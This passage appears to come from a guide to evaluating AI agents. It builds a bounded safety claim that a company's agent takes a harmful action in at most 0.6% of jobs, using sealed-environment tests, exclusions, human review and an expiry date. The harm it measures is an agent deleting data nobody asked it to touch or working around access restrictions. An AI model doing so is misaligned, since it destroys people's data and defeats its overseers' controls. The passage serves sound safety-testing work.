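The team has built an imitation of the most common outside service, so the sealed copy now covers 99% of requests. The team has also repeated the random sample of 520 jobs. Because the company particularly wants to run jobs overnight, the team has added 273 long jobs to the 26 already in the sample. All 299 long jobs were clean. The team could then write the following claim.

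**"In jobs that meet the conditions below, the agent takes a harmful action in at most 0.6% of all jobs and at most 1% of jobs longer than eight hours, each with 95% confidence."**

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| System | The tested model version, with the company's current instructions and tools |
| Harmful action | Deleting data that nobody asked it to touch, or working around an access restriction; two people read the record of each run |
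| Covered conditions | Jobs of up to 12 hours from the company's own employees, in the languages and code that appear in the past three months of requests, with command approval on or off |
| Excluded conditions | Outside services that the sealed copy can't imitate (1% of requests), live production credentials, payroll data, a second agent as the only reviewer, and deliberate attacks |
| Evidence | 520 jobs picked at random from requests, plus 273 extra long jobs; no harmful actions |
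| Linking assumption | The agent behaves in real use as it does in the sealed copy, and new requests within the covered conditions resemble the old ones |
| Check on that assumption | Two people review 300 randomly chosen real jobs in the first month |
| Expiry | After three months, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools or permissions change, or if the agent takes a harmful action or nearly does |

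Testing additional long jobs makes the claim much less sensitive to changes in use. With only 26 long jobs tested, the overall bound would have risen to 2.7% if long jobs grew to a quarter of the total. With 299, it stays below 0.6% even if half of all jobs are long.

The company has to enforce the exclusions, because employees won't consult a table before giving the agent a job. It can block payroll data and the remaining outside services. If the block on those services fails and every such job goes wrong, the overall bound rises to 1.6%. The team has no comparable figure for live production credentials, since it doesn't know how many jobs would have them.

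A bound of 0.6% still allows about 11 harmful jobs a month. That rate may be acceptable if the harm is a deleted file the company can restore from backup, but not if it is the permanent loss of customer data. To lower the bound for such a loss to one job in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 jobs without one, or more than 12 years of requests at the current rate. It would do better to block the agent's access to live credentials and test whether the block works.
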